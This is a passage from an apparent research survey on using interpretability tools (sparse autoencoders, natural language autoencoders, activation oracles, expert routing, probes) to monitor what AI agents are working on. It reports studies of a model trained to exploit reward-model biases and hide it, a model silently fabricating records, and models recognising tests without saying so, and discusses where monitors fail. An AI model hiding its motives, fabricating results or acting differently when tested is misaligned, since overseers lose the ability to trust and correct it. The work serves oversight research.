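They then removed the features whose names had failed the test, and the themes generally matched the labels less well, with stricter tests giving worse matches. The features that best reveal a topic are often ones that nobody can name reliably. Joh and Yu's method, MonoTM, therefore uses every feature to work out a document's mixture of themes, but only the well-named ones to describe them. Leaving some features out of the descriptions may matter little. In the Reuters collection, about 71% of the excluded features most closely tied to a theme seemed to track formatting, numbers or the style of financial news.

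These studies analysed finished documents, and Girrbach and Akata, like Joh and Yu, used embeddings from separate models built for that purpose. Zheng and colleagues' method is closer to monitoring because it counts features in the activations of a model that can also write, and it could be applied to an agent's transcripts instead of documents. But grouping favours common subjects. If 20 of a million transcripts concern stolen passwords, a topic model with 100 themes is unlikely to have one for passwords. Themes can show what a system usually works on, but a rare departure from that work is more likely to show up in individual features, provided the dictionary has one for it.

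### Concepts missing from the dictionary

An SAE tends to learn concepts that are frequent in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the effects of this when they tested ways to audit a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the systems that score a language model's answers during training). Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave those recipes higher scores.

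An AI auditor then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. Its SAE, trained only on generic text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help the auditor. An SAE had helped in an earlier version of the test by Bricken and colleagues, but that SAE's training data included the fake documents.

This weakens the case for using a dictionary to find unexpected topics. The SAE does not need a list of topics, but its training data limits what it can find, much as a list would. A larger dictionary or more varied data should fill some gaps, though nobody can check whether a concept they have not thought of is missing.

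### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in free text instead of using a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. It uses three copies of a language model. The target is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The activation verbaliser describes one of the target's activations in up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor then estimates the activation from that description alone.

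The verbaliser's prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and converts its own activation at the last token into a guess, ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

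The reconstructor learns this directly, since the correct answer, h, is known. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the smallest errors.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

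This objective doesn't require readable English, and an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from its initial style.

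To check whether the two networks had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A description with a high FVE may still leave out the part of an activation that matters. In the workspace experiments described earlier, the part that mattered most for a model's reports made up only a small share of a concept's variance. A description could omit something that small and still reconstruct the activation well.

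In the audit of the misaligned model, the NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias, the concept that the SAE lacked, and sometimes named the invented Oxford study. The NLA's training text had included neither, but the NLA had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held the relevant knowledge. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data that had implanted the motive found it in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without an NLA. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the general concept. Anthropic has also used descriptions to find out why a model answered English prompts in other languages, which a later section covers.

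### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles are verbalisers that answer questions, such as "What is the assistant trying to do?", instead of writing a free description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the target model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In a third kind, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the passage that the activations came from. Any text contains the answers for this task, so the training data is unlimited.

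The oracles could answer some questions unlike those in their training. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from their activations. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

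Predictive concept decoders, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also answer questions, but they first pass the activation through a small set of learned concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this bottleneck as a way of grounding the answers in the model's internal mechanism. Because an answer can use only the concepts that get through, an overseer can inspect what it was based on. However, the bottleneck could omit an unfamiliar concept, as a feature dictionary can.

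One disadvantage of using questions to find unlisted topics is that a question suggests an answer. If an overseer asks whether an agent is thinking about passwords, the oracle may answer yes because passwords would be plausible in that setting. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. An open question such as "What is this about?" suggests less, but the oracle still has to be trained on cases where someone knows the answer. An NLA needs such data only for its warm start, and it produces descriptions without a leading question, so a description that mentions passwords is stronger evidence than an oracle's yes.

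### Invented details and more reliable themes

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. The description of one passage about Korean historical records contained claims at three levels: the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), named entities (a historical figure called Jungjong) and specific details such as supposed quotations. One false claim was that the passage referred to a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, though that source does belong to the right dynasty and subject.

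The same pattern held across many texts. They supported claims about themes more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details.

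This is encouraging for identifying what a model is working on, because a topic is a theme. But at 64%, more than a third of the claims about themes are still unsupported, and mistaking one topic for a related one can be serious when the labels are fine-grained. Suppose an agent processes a pesticide invoice and the description mentions a nerve agent, which is chemically similar to some insecticides. The broad reading, "toxic chemicals", would be correct, but the detail that triggered an alarm would be invented.

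Repetition helps separate true claims from false ones. The researchers described the activations at each text's last ten tokens and found that claims in the last description were more likely to be true when more of the earlier descriptions repeated them. In the Korean passage, one token's description might name a source that the next nine omit, while nearly all of them mention the dynasty. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than for single claims. The ten descriptions are not independent, though, because the activations at neighbouring tokens reflect nearly the same text and could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake.

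The reconstructor is less useful as a check. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on.

All these checks test claims about the input text. Searching a passage can verify that it mentions Jungjong, but no similar check exists for a claim that the model is thinking about Jungjong. In the cases that matter most to an overseer, what the text is about and what the model is thinking about can differ. If an agent reads an invoice while thinking about passwords, a description that attributes the passwords to the invoice would count as a confabulation, even though it correctly identified what the agent was thinking about. A description can also match the text perfectly and miss something the model is thinking about that the text doesn't mention.

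Interventions provide some evidence about the model's own thinking. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", though the edit succeeded only about half the time and some completions were garbled. This supports the claim that the model planned "rabbit", but it is little evidence of how often other claims of this kind are true.

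In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions on clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reliably made up the missing record without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage included phrases such as "mock license records", which reflect the fabrication even though the model's text presented the record as real. On transcripts without fabrication, only about 1% of descriptions wrongly suggested that the model had made something up. The results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to use this test to compare versions of the method.

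### Why better reconstruction does not mean better descriptions

Later studies of smaller open models found more fabrication than Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. After the warm start, the text supported 21% of the NLA's claims. By the end of training, that share fell to 7.6%, while the FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

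They also changed the warm start. In one version, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the normal NLA's, although 99.3% of its claims were false.

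False descriptions can work this well for at least two reasons. First, they usually quoted the last token correctly, which accounts for much of the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start covered only the last token reached 0.67. Second, the false claims were often related to the text, and the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods went with which texts. For example, normal and false-start descriptions of a passage about strength training both mentioned exercise, but the false-start ones described a passage about a book.

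*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) states the underlying objection more generally. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a shelfmark leads a librarian to the right book without describing it. This seems correct, so a good reconstruction score is not enough reason to believe a description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) therefore proposes judging each claim in a description separately.

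An imperfect description may still convey the topic. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the source's topic, sentiment, tense and other properties.

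However, the judge had a set of possible answers for each question, so the result does not show that someone reading a description without those options would name the topic correctly. Choosing "sport" over "business" is easier than noticing a subject that nobody has suggested. The descriptions seem useful for identifying fairly broad topics, but it is less certain how well they reveal unexpected ones.

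Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims on the Claude models. The difference may come from the models, the amount of training or how each group counted errors. Neither study found that more training on reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

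### Reducing invention and cost

Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps in the usual way, then for another 50 with a judge that rewarded claims the text supported and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. One source text was an announcement about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the judge described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

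Bazzani and Mossing considered the vagueness a defect, and it is one when investigating a model's reasoning. For topic monitoring, the vaguer description is arguably better, since it gives the right subject and leaves out the wrong universities. Vagueness would become a problem if it merged subjects the overseer needs to tell apart.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. The usual objective rewards a description for pointing to the average of all activations that fit it. Suppose an activation might point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the usual objective does not reward this information. Their version, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help remove random noise from the activation. If a noisy activation could be either "up" or "right", knowing that it is horizontal shows that it is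 "right". On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the judge's accuracy on questions about the source stayed at 84%.

The amount of output required also limits how far an overseer can rely on descriptions. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With 64-token stretches, the same transcript would need only 157 descriptions, or about 80,000 tokens. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because signs of them were concentrated at the start of the reply. It made fabrications easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the fabricated passage. Topics that persist for a paragraph should likewise become easier to detect,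 but averaging could hide a brief mention of a password.

The descriptions are therefore better suited to examining a sample of transcripts than to monitoring everything a system does. When a theme recurs in that sample and other evidence supports it, designers can collect examples and train a classifier that uses little compute to check every token for it.

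## Identifying which skills and knowledge are in use

An overseer who knows only that an agent is reasoning about invoices can't tell whether it is adding them up or checking them against a contract. The first premise therefore covers skills as well as topics.

Skills are harder to identify, partly because the same skill serves many domains. A method that looks for what accounting texts have in common will find accounting rather than addition. A model can also use a skill without representing any word for it. For example, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" during the copying task, but no numbers when the model kept its lines to a regular width.

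*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) reports early evidence that models can represent a skill compactly. The researchers gave models lists of example pairs, such as words and their opposites, and found a few attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) whose outputs carried the demonstrated operation. They added these outputs together to get a single function vector. When they inserted this vector as the model processed a prompt without examples, the model tended to perform the operation. The words that a function vector favoured were often possible answers, but they were not enough to rebuild the vector, so someone who read only those words would miss part of the operation. Finding a function vector also requires knowing which operation to demonstrate, which an overseer may not know.

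### Tracing an addition

Researchers build an attribution graph by working backwards from a model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features replace the original's MLPs. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at a time. In the graph for a prompt, each active feature is a node, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. Extra nodes represent the replacement model's errors. The researchers removed the weak contributors, grouped related features by hand and then intervened on the original model to check the graph's predictions.

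For the prompt "36+59=", the graph had two parallel routes. One estimated the sum. The other handled the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes produced 95.

To identify such features, Lindsey and colleagues plotted each one's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots helped because the ordinary texts that activated the "6 plus 9" feature had no obvious common theme. One was a table of astronomical observations in which a measurement period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Others were a table of monthly costs and a list of references, where the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year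 before the journal was founded, gives the article's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

A topic monitor would probably have labelled these passages as astronomy, business and materials science without detecting that the model was adding numbers in all three. But an overseer who saw only the addition feature could not have told which subject each passage was about.

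Specialised knowledge can be more distinctive. In another experiment, the model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. Asked to suggest one more symptom to check for, it chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that the model had also represented. The graph showed which medical knowledge the answer depended on.

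Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among these successes. Each graph covers one prompt and takes a person time to interpret. It also treats attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens. How the model recognises that a table or a citation requires addition remains an open question. Attribution graphs are therefore better for investigating an incident, or for finding features worth monitoring, than for following a busy agent.

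### Which experts run

Mixture-of-experts models, or MoEs, produce a simpler record of their computation. In these models, the MLP in a layer is replaced by many smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If h is the activation that reaches the router and P is a matrix with one row per expert, the router computes a list of scores

g = P · h

and runs only the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs:

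output = Σ s(e) · E(e, h), over the k selected experts

E(e, h) is the output of expert e, and s(e) is a weight that depends on the scores. With k = 2 and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a softmax over the selected scores gives the first two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others do not run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts at each layer.

Recording these choices takes only a few numbers per layer and token. But the scores depend only on h, so the choice of experts can't contain any information about the topic that the activation lacks. At best, routing summarizes what a probe could find in a form that is easier to record or read.

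Early reports disagreed on whether experts correspond to domains. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported little specialisation in Mixtral, an MoE from Mistral AI. *OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, published the same year, reported that texts from different domains used markedly different experts in OLMoE. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think Mixtral was an exception because its experts probably began as copies of a single network.

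Another measure also shows that OLMoE uses many of the same experts across domains. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and compared the sets of experts with the highest average weight in each. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either, so two sets of eight with seven in common would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in OLMoE and in two other models. They call the shared experts a "standing committee", and their examples suggest that these experts handle syntax and the structure of reasoning while less-used experts supply domain knowledge. However, they normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, when the model is about to pick an answer whatever the subject, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary text.

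Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, conclude that such experts do exist. In each of ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, they looked for the expert that was most active on mathematics questions and most selective for the tokens that mattered there. Tripling that expert's routing weight improved every model's score on a sample of such questions, by 3% to 45%. This shows that the expert helps with mathematics, but it does not establish that the expert is mostly idle during other work, which an overseer would also need to know.

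Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts specialise in narrow operations. They had a language model describe each expert's role from the passages where the expert contributed most to the residual stream, then tested the descriptions much as Joh and Yu tested their feature names. F1 scores were mostly above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues phrases after "and" or "or". A few are closer to domain experts, such as one for patents and legal documents.

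These descriptions come closer than any list of domains to identifying skills from routing, but closing a bracket is a much smaller operation than translating a letter. Herbst and colleagues also found that late-layer experts looked far more specialised when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 groups rather than 10. This is weaker evidence than the descriptions, because finer groups tend to raise the measure of specialisation automatically.

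### Neurons inside the experts

The disagreement over domains partly disappears when researchers look inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored individual neurons in six models. A neuron's score is the total size of its router-weighted contributions to the layer's output over a set of texts. For each kind of text (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code), the researchers kept the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

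Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. The neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also served other domains, but the router tended to favour the experts that held more of them. This explains how routing can show some preference by domain even though few experts are specific to a single domain.

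Multiple-choice and free-form texts with similar content shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A monitor trained to recognise chemistry from exam questions might therefore miss it in an agent's working notes. Each sample also contained 64 documents, far more text than a live monitor would have to work with.

An overseer also can't rely on routing while the model reads the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared a difficult exam question with a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the two texts activated nearly the same experts during reading, and the patterns diverged only as the model wrote its answer to the question. They also ran solutions to competition mathematics problems through three MoEs. Solutions to the same problem written by two different models shared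 about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems written by one model. The test covered only mathematics, so it provides little evidence about whether routing can distinguish domains, but it suggests that routing depends on how a solution is written as well as on the problem.

### Training experts to follow domains

Developers can also train a model so that its experts correspond to domains. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) does this without domain labels. Most documents stay within one subject, so during training all the tokens in a document are restricted to a shared pool of experts, the ones with the highest average routing probability across the document. For example, the router might pick 8 experts for each token from a pool of 32. Different documents can have different pools, and the pool size varies at random so that the model does not depend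 on one size.

They compared EMO with a standard MoE of the same design, trained on the same trillion tokens. Both models have 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy with 25% of experts | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| Loss of accuracy with 12.5% of experts | about 15 points | about 3 points |
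| Full model, MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Full model, nine other multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Full model, five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Full model, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

In the first two rows, the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to each domain. EMO could work without the rest because its experts had come to specialise by subject. When the researchers clustered tokens by their routing, the standard model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health, news reporting and US politics. The experts EMO used for different domains also overlapped less than the standard model's.

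Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the full EMO matches the standard model, but it scored slightly lower on most tests, so organising experts by domain seems to reduce performance a little at this scale. They suggest that a developer could investigate when a model answers a mathematics question while strongly activating experts associated with creative writing. This is very close to Drexler's proposal, but they did not test it as a monitor. It would also detect only the subject a model is working on. A model that organises its experts by domain may use the same health experts to translate a prescription and to check it for errors.

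Routing can also differ by language without special training. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 34 of the 128 experts in one Nemotron model were used preferentially for either Hebrew or English, as were more than half of the experts in a Qwen model. This might help an overseer notice that a model is working in another language, but not determine whether it is translating or only reading.

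### Services and tool calls

In chapter 39 of his report, Drexler discusses his expectation that general ability would come from many specialised services. If it did, a record of the calls to those services would show which competence was in use. He thought this structure would come from assembling components rather than from dividing up a single system. He also argued that giving a system outside capabilities can limit those it develops internally. For example, a system that has always had a calculator may learn less arithmetic.

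The closest modern equivalent is an agent's log of calls to tools and other agents. If the invoice agent calls a currency converter, the log shows exactly which skill it used and the amounts it converted. A call to a general tool such as a command line reveals less, because the agent could use it to compute late fees or to search for passwords. The overseer therefore has to read the commands as well as the tool's name.

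Calls to sub-agents are similarly ambiguous. A "tax specialist" is often the same general model with different instructions, and the log records the main agent's request but not the skills or knowledge the sub-agent used to answer it. The main agent can also add up the invoices without calling a tool, so an unused calculator does not mean that no arithmetic took place. Tool logs are good evidence of skills that a model can use only through a narrow tool, but they provide little evidence about skills it has learned.

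### Keeping knowledge in one part of a model

Developers can try to recreate some of the separation Drexler had in mind by controlling where a model stores what it learns. In normal training, each text produces a gradient, which tells the training software how to adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024), in which Cloud and colleagues introduced the method of that name, multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

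new parameters = old parameters − step size × mask × gradient

In this simplified form, a mask of 1 allows a parameter to be adjusted and a mask of 0 prevents it. If the mask for texts about virology is 0 everywhere except in one group of parameters, only that group learns directly from those texts. Deleting the group afterwards should remove much of the model's knowledge of virology.

Some virology will always turn up in unlabelled texts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a variant designed to tolerate such labelling mistakes. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its attention heads and MLP neurons for biology. Text labelled as biology updated only these reserved parts. During training on some of the other text, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model learned to work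 without them. Text without a confident label updated the whole model. In related experiments with stories in two languages, unlabelled examples of the target language still mostly updated the reserved parts, presumably because those parts were already better at predicting it.

Deleting the reserved parts left the model with less knowledge of biology, at a given level of general knowledge, than models trained on filtered data. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Training with reserved parts slowed learning of everything else by 6%.

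In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each domain its own removable module. Their method, GRAM, adds several small MLPs beside the main one in every layer. They trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and found that switching off a module had much the same effect as leaving its domain out of the training data. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Producing five combinations of abilities took a fifth of the computing power needed to train five separate models.

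The separation is incomplete. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured performance as the fraction of a normal model's training needed to predict equally well. Story categories whose modules were on scored 0.95 on average. One category whose module was off still scored 0.61, and a model that had never seen that category scored 0.65. Evidently, much of what helps a model predict one kind of story can be learned from the others. The researchers also sometimes trained the model's core directly on the restricted texts because they found that this improved performance.

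Unlike an MoE, GRAM has no router that chooses modules for each token. The people who run the model decide which modules are on, so whether a module is on shows what they have permitted, not what the model is doing. For the invoice agent, they could switch off the cybersecurity module, which would restore some of Drexler's assurance that a system lacks skills far from its task. If they left it on, they could still measure how much it contributed at each token. A large contribution during routine bookkeeping would be worth investigating, although the core might know enough about passwords not to need the module.

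These experiments separate subjects, which are easier to label than skills. A developer can collect texts about virology, but persuasion and planning appear in texts of every kind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) moves closer to separating skills. It applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to try to confine unwanted behaviour to a removable set of added parameters. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier work on gradient routing in reinforcement learning had used only a 273,000-parameter model in a tiny grid world.

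### How distinct the footprints are

The first premise is fairly secure for broad domains of knowledge. Different kinds of text activate clearly different neurons, at least when researchers average over many documents, and models can be trained so that the differences also show in which experts they use. The evidence for skills is weaker. Addition, the best-understood example, looks much the same in astronomy and accounting, and many of the operations researchers have found are too small to appear on an overseer's list. It is not yet clear how to get from thousands of features for digits, brackets and conjunctions to a reliable reading such as "translation".

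Skills can still help an overseer who considers them together with topics. An agent that reconciles invoices has good reason to search through files, and may have an innocent reason to mention passwords. Searching files for passwords is suspicious, even though neither the skill nor the topic would be suspicious alone.

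## What internal readings add to reading the text

If a probe shows that the invoice agent is working on invoices, the overseer learns nothing new, because the prompt already mentions them. The third premise therefore requires readings that are accurate and that also give the overseer information the text does not, or give it sooner or with fewer resources. The text here includes the model's inputs and outputs, its chain of thought, and its answers when asked what it is doing.

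### What a reader of the text can already tell

Most topics can be identified from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in sentences, and used several tests to track how informative the descriptions were. They expect that a language model given the full input would do well on all of these tests. The tests can rank versions of the method, but they cannot show that describing activations is better than reading the transcript.

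A model's weights and the tokens so far determine its activations, apart from small numerical differences, so anyone who has both can recompute the activations later. The activations therefore contain no information about a topic beyond what is in the text and weights together. But reading them can reveal the results of work the model has already done, such as an inference that another reader of the same text would not have made.

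Text classifiers often perform nearly as well as probes when both learn from the same examples. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) studied agents that held a secret, such as a token for deploying software, while a second agent spent up to 20 rounds pressing them to reveal it. Before the model wrote any output for a call (one request to the model), a probe had to predict whether that call would leak the secret. Raghav compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

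On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.98, and a commercial text monitor with no training on the task scored 0.75. A simple classifier that counted the words in the latest message scored 0.96 after training on the same labelled calls as the probe, so most of the probe's lead over the commercial monitor came from the labels. *Computation, Not Memory*, a 2026 study of how agents keep track of locked files, also reports no clear advantage for probes over a word-count classifier. In that study, a program that replayed the visible history recovered every lock exactly.

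Probes look better when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether probes can identify which capability a query requires, which is close to identifying a skill. On 220 queries with deceptive surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. A current language model reads far better than either classifier, so this result shows an advantage only over simple text methods.

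### Whether the original run matters

An activation monitor might work because the activations from the original run contain information found nowhere else, or just because the same model has processed the same words. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tried to separate these explanations. In their main task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The model answered in a single token without a chain of thought, so the transcript contained no reasoning.

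Each monitor consisted of a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the exchange had ended. It could use the activations behind the exchange but not change them. One monitor learned from the original exchange, and three others learned from altered versions:

- a light paraphrase of the user's message;
- the exact words of the exchange, packed into a single user message;
- the exact exchange, with an added system prompt that described it as a replay of an earlier run.

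All four monitors had to predict what the model had done in the original run. Their AUROC on new examples was:

| Monitor's source | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original exchange | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

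The original activations always did best, but they beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. The last row uses only the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers, which an overseer could get from the model's output without looking at any intermediate layer.

The gap was often larger in cases where the paraphrase changed what the model would have done without the hint. Every method did worse on these cases, by up to 0.275 for the answer margin. In a test on one model, original activations also helped the monitor predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet seen.

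These results weaken the idea that activations are a private record of a particular run. They do not show that an overseer needs only the transcript, because all the altered versions went through the same model, and an overseer without the weights could not have built any of these monitors. The task also concerned the cause of an answer, which is usually harder to read from a transcript than the answer's topic.

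### Russian before the first Russian word

The clearest example of an internal reading showing something the text did not comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case from Anthropic's system card for the model, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

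The auditors used an activation verbaliser to describe the model's activations at each token of the message. At the word "next", the description already mentioned Russian, and at "sitting" it mentioned broken English that was probably a translation from Russian. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also activated at "next". "Vodka", the first obvious hint of Russia, came later in the sentence. When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

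The auditors found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In the internal readings, references to the language the model would switch to appeared long before it wrote in that language, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this pattern led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but not the reply. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint cues. They later found training data that matched this description.

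Another reader of the message would have had little reason to mention Russian at the word "next". The internal reading was informative because it described this model's own interpretation of the message, which faulty training data had made odd. However, all five transcripts came from known language switches, so they do not show how often such references appear when no switch follows. The text also revealed the fault eventually, since the reply was in Russian, but the activations gave an earlier sign and a good idea of where to look for the cause.

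A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the transcript if the situation was a test according to any description. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its text. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can directly check what the model took its situation to be, but more realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate, as one would expect.

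On one evaluation, references to being tested appeared more often in the model's text than in the descriptions, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage containing them. Someone reading the whole text would have seen that passage.

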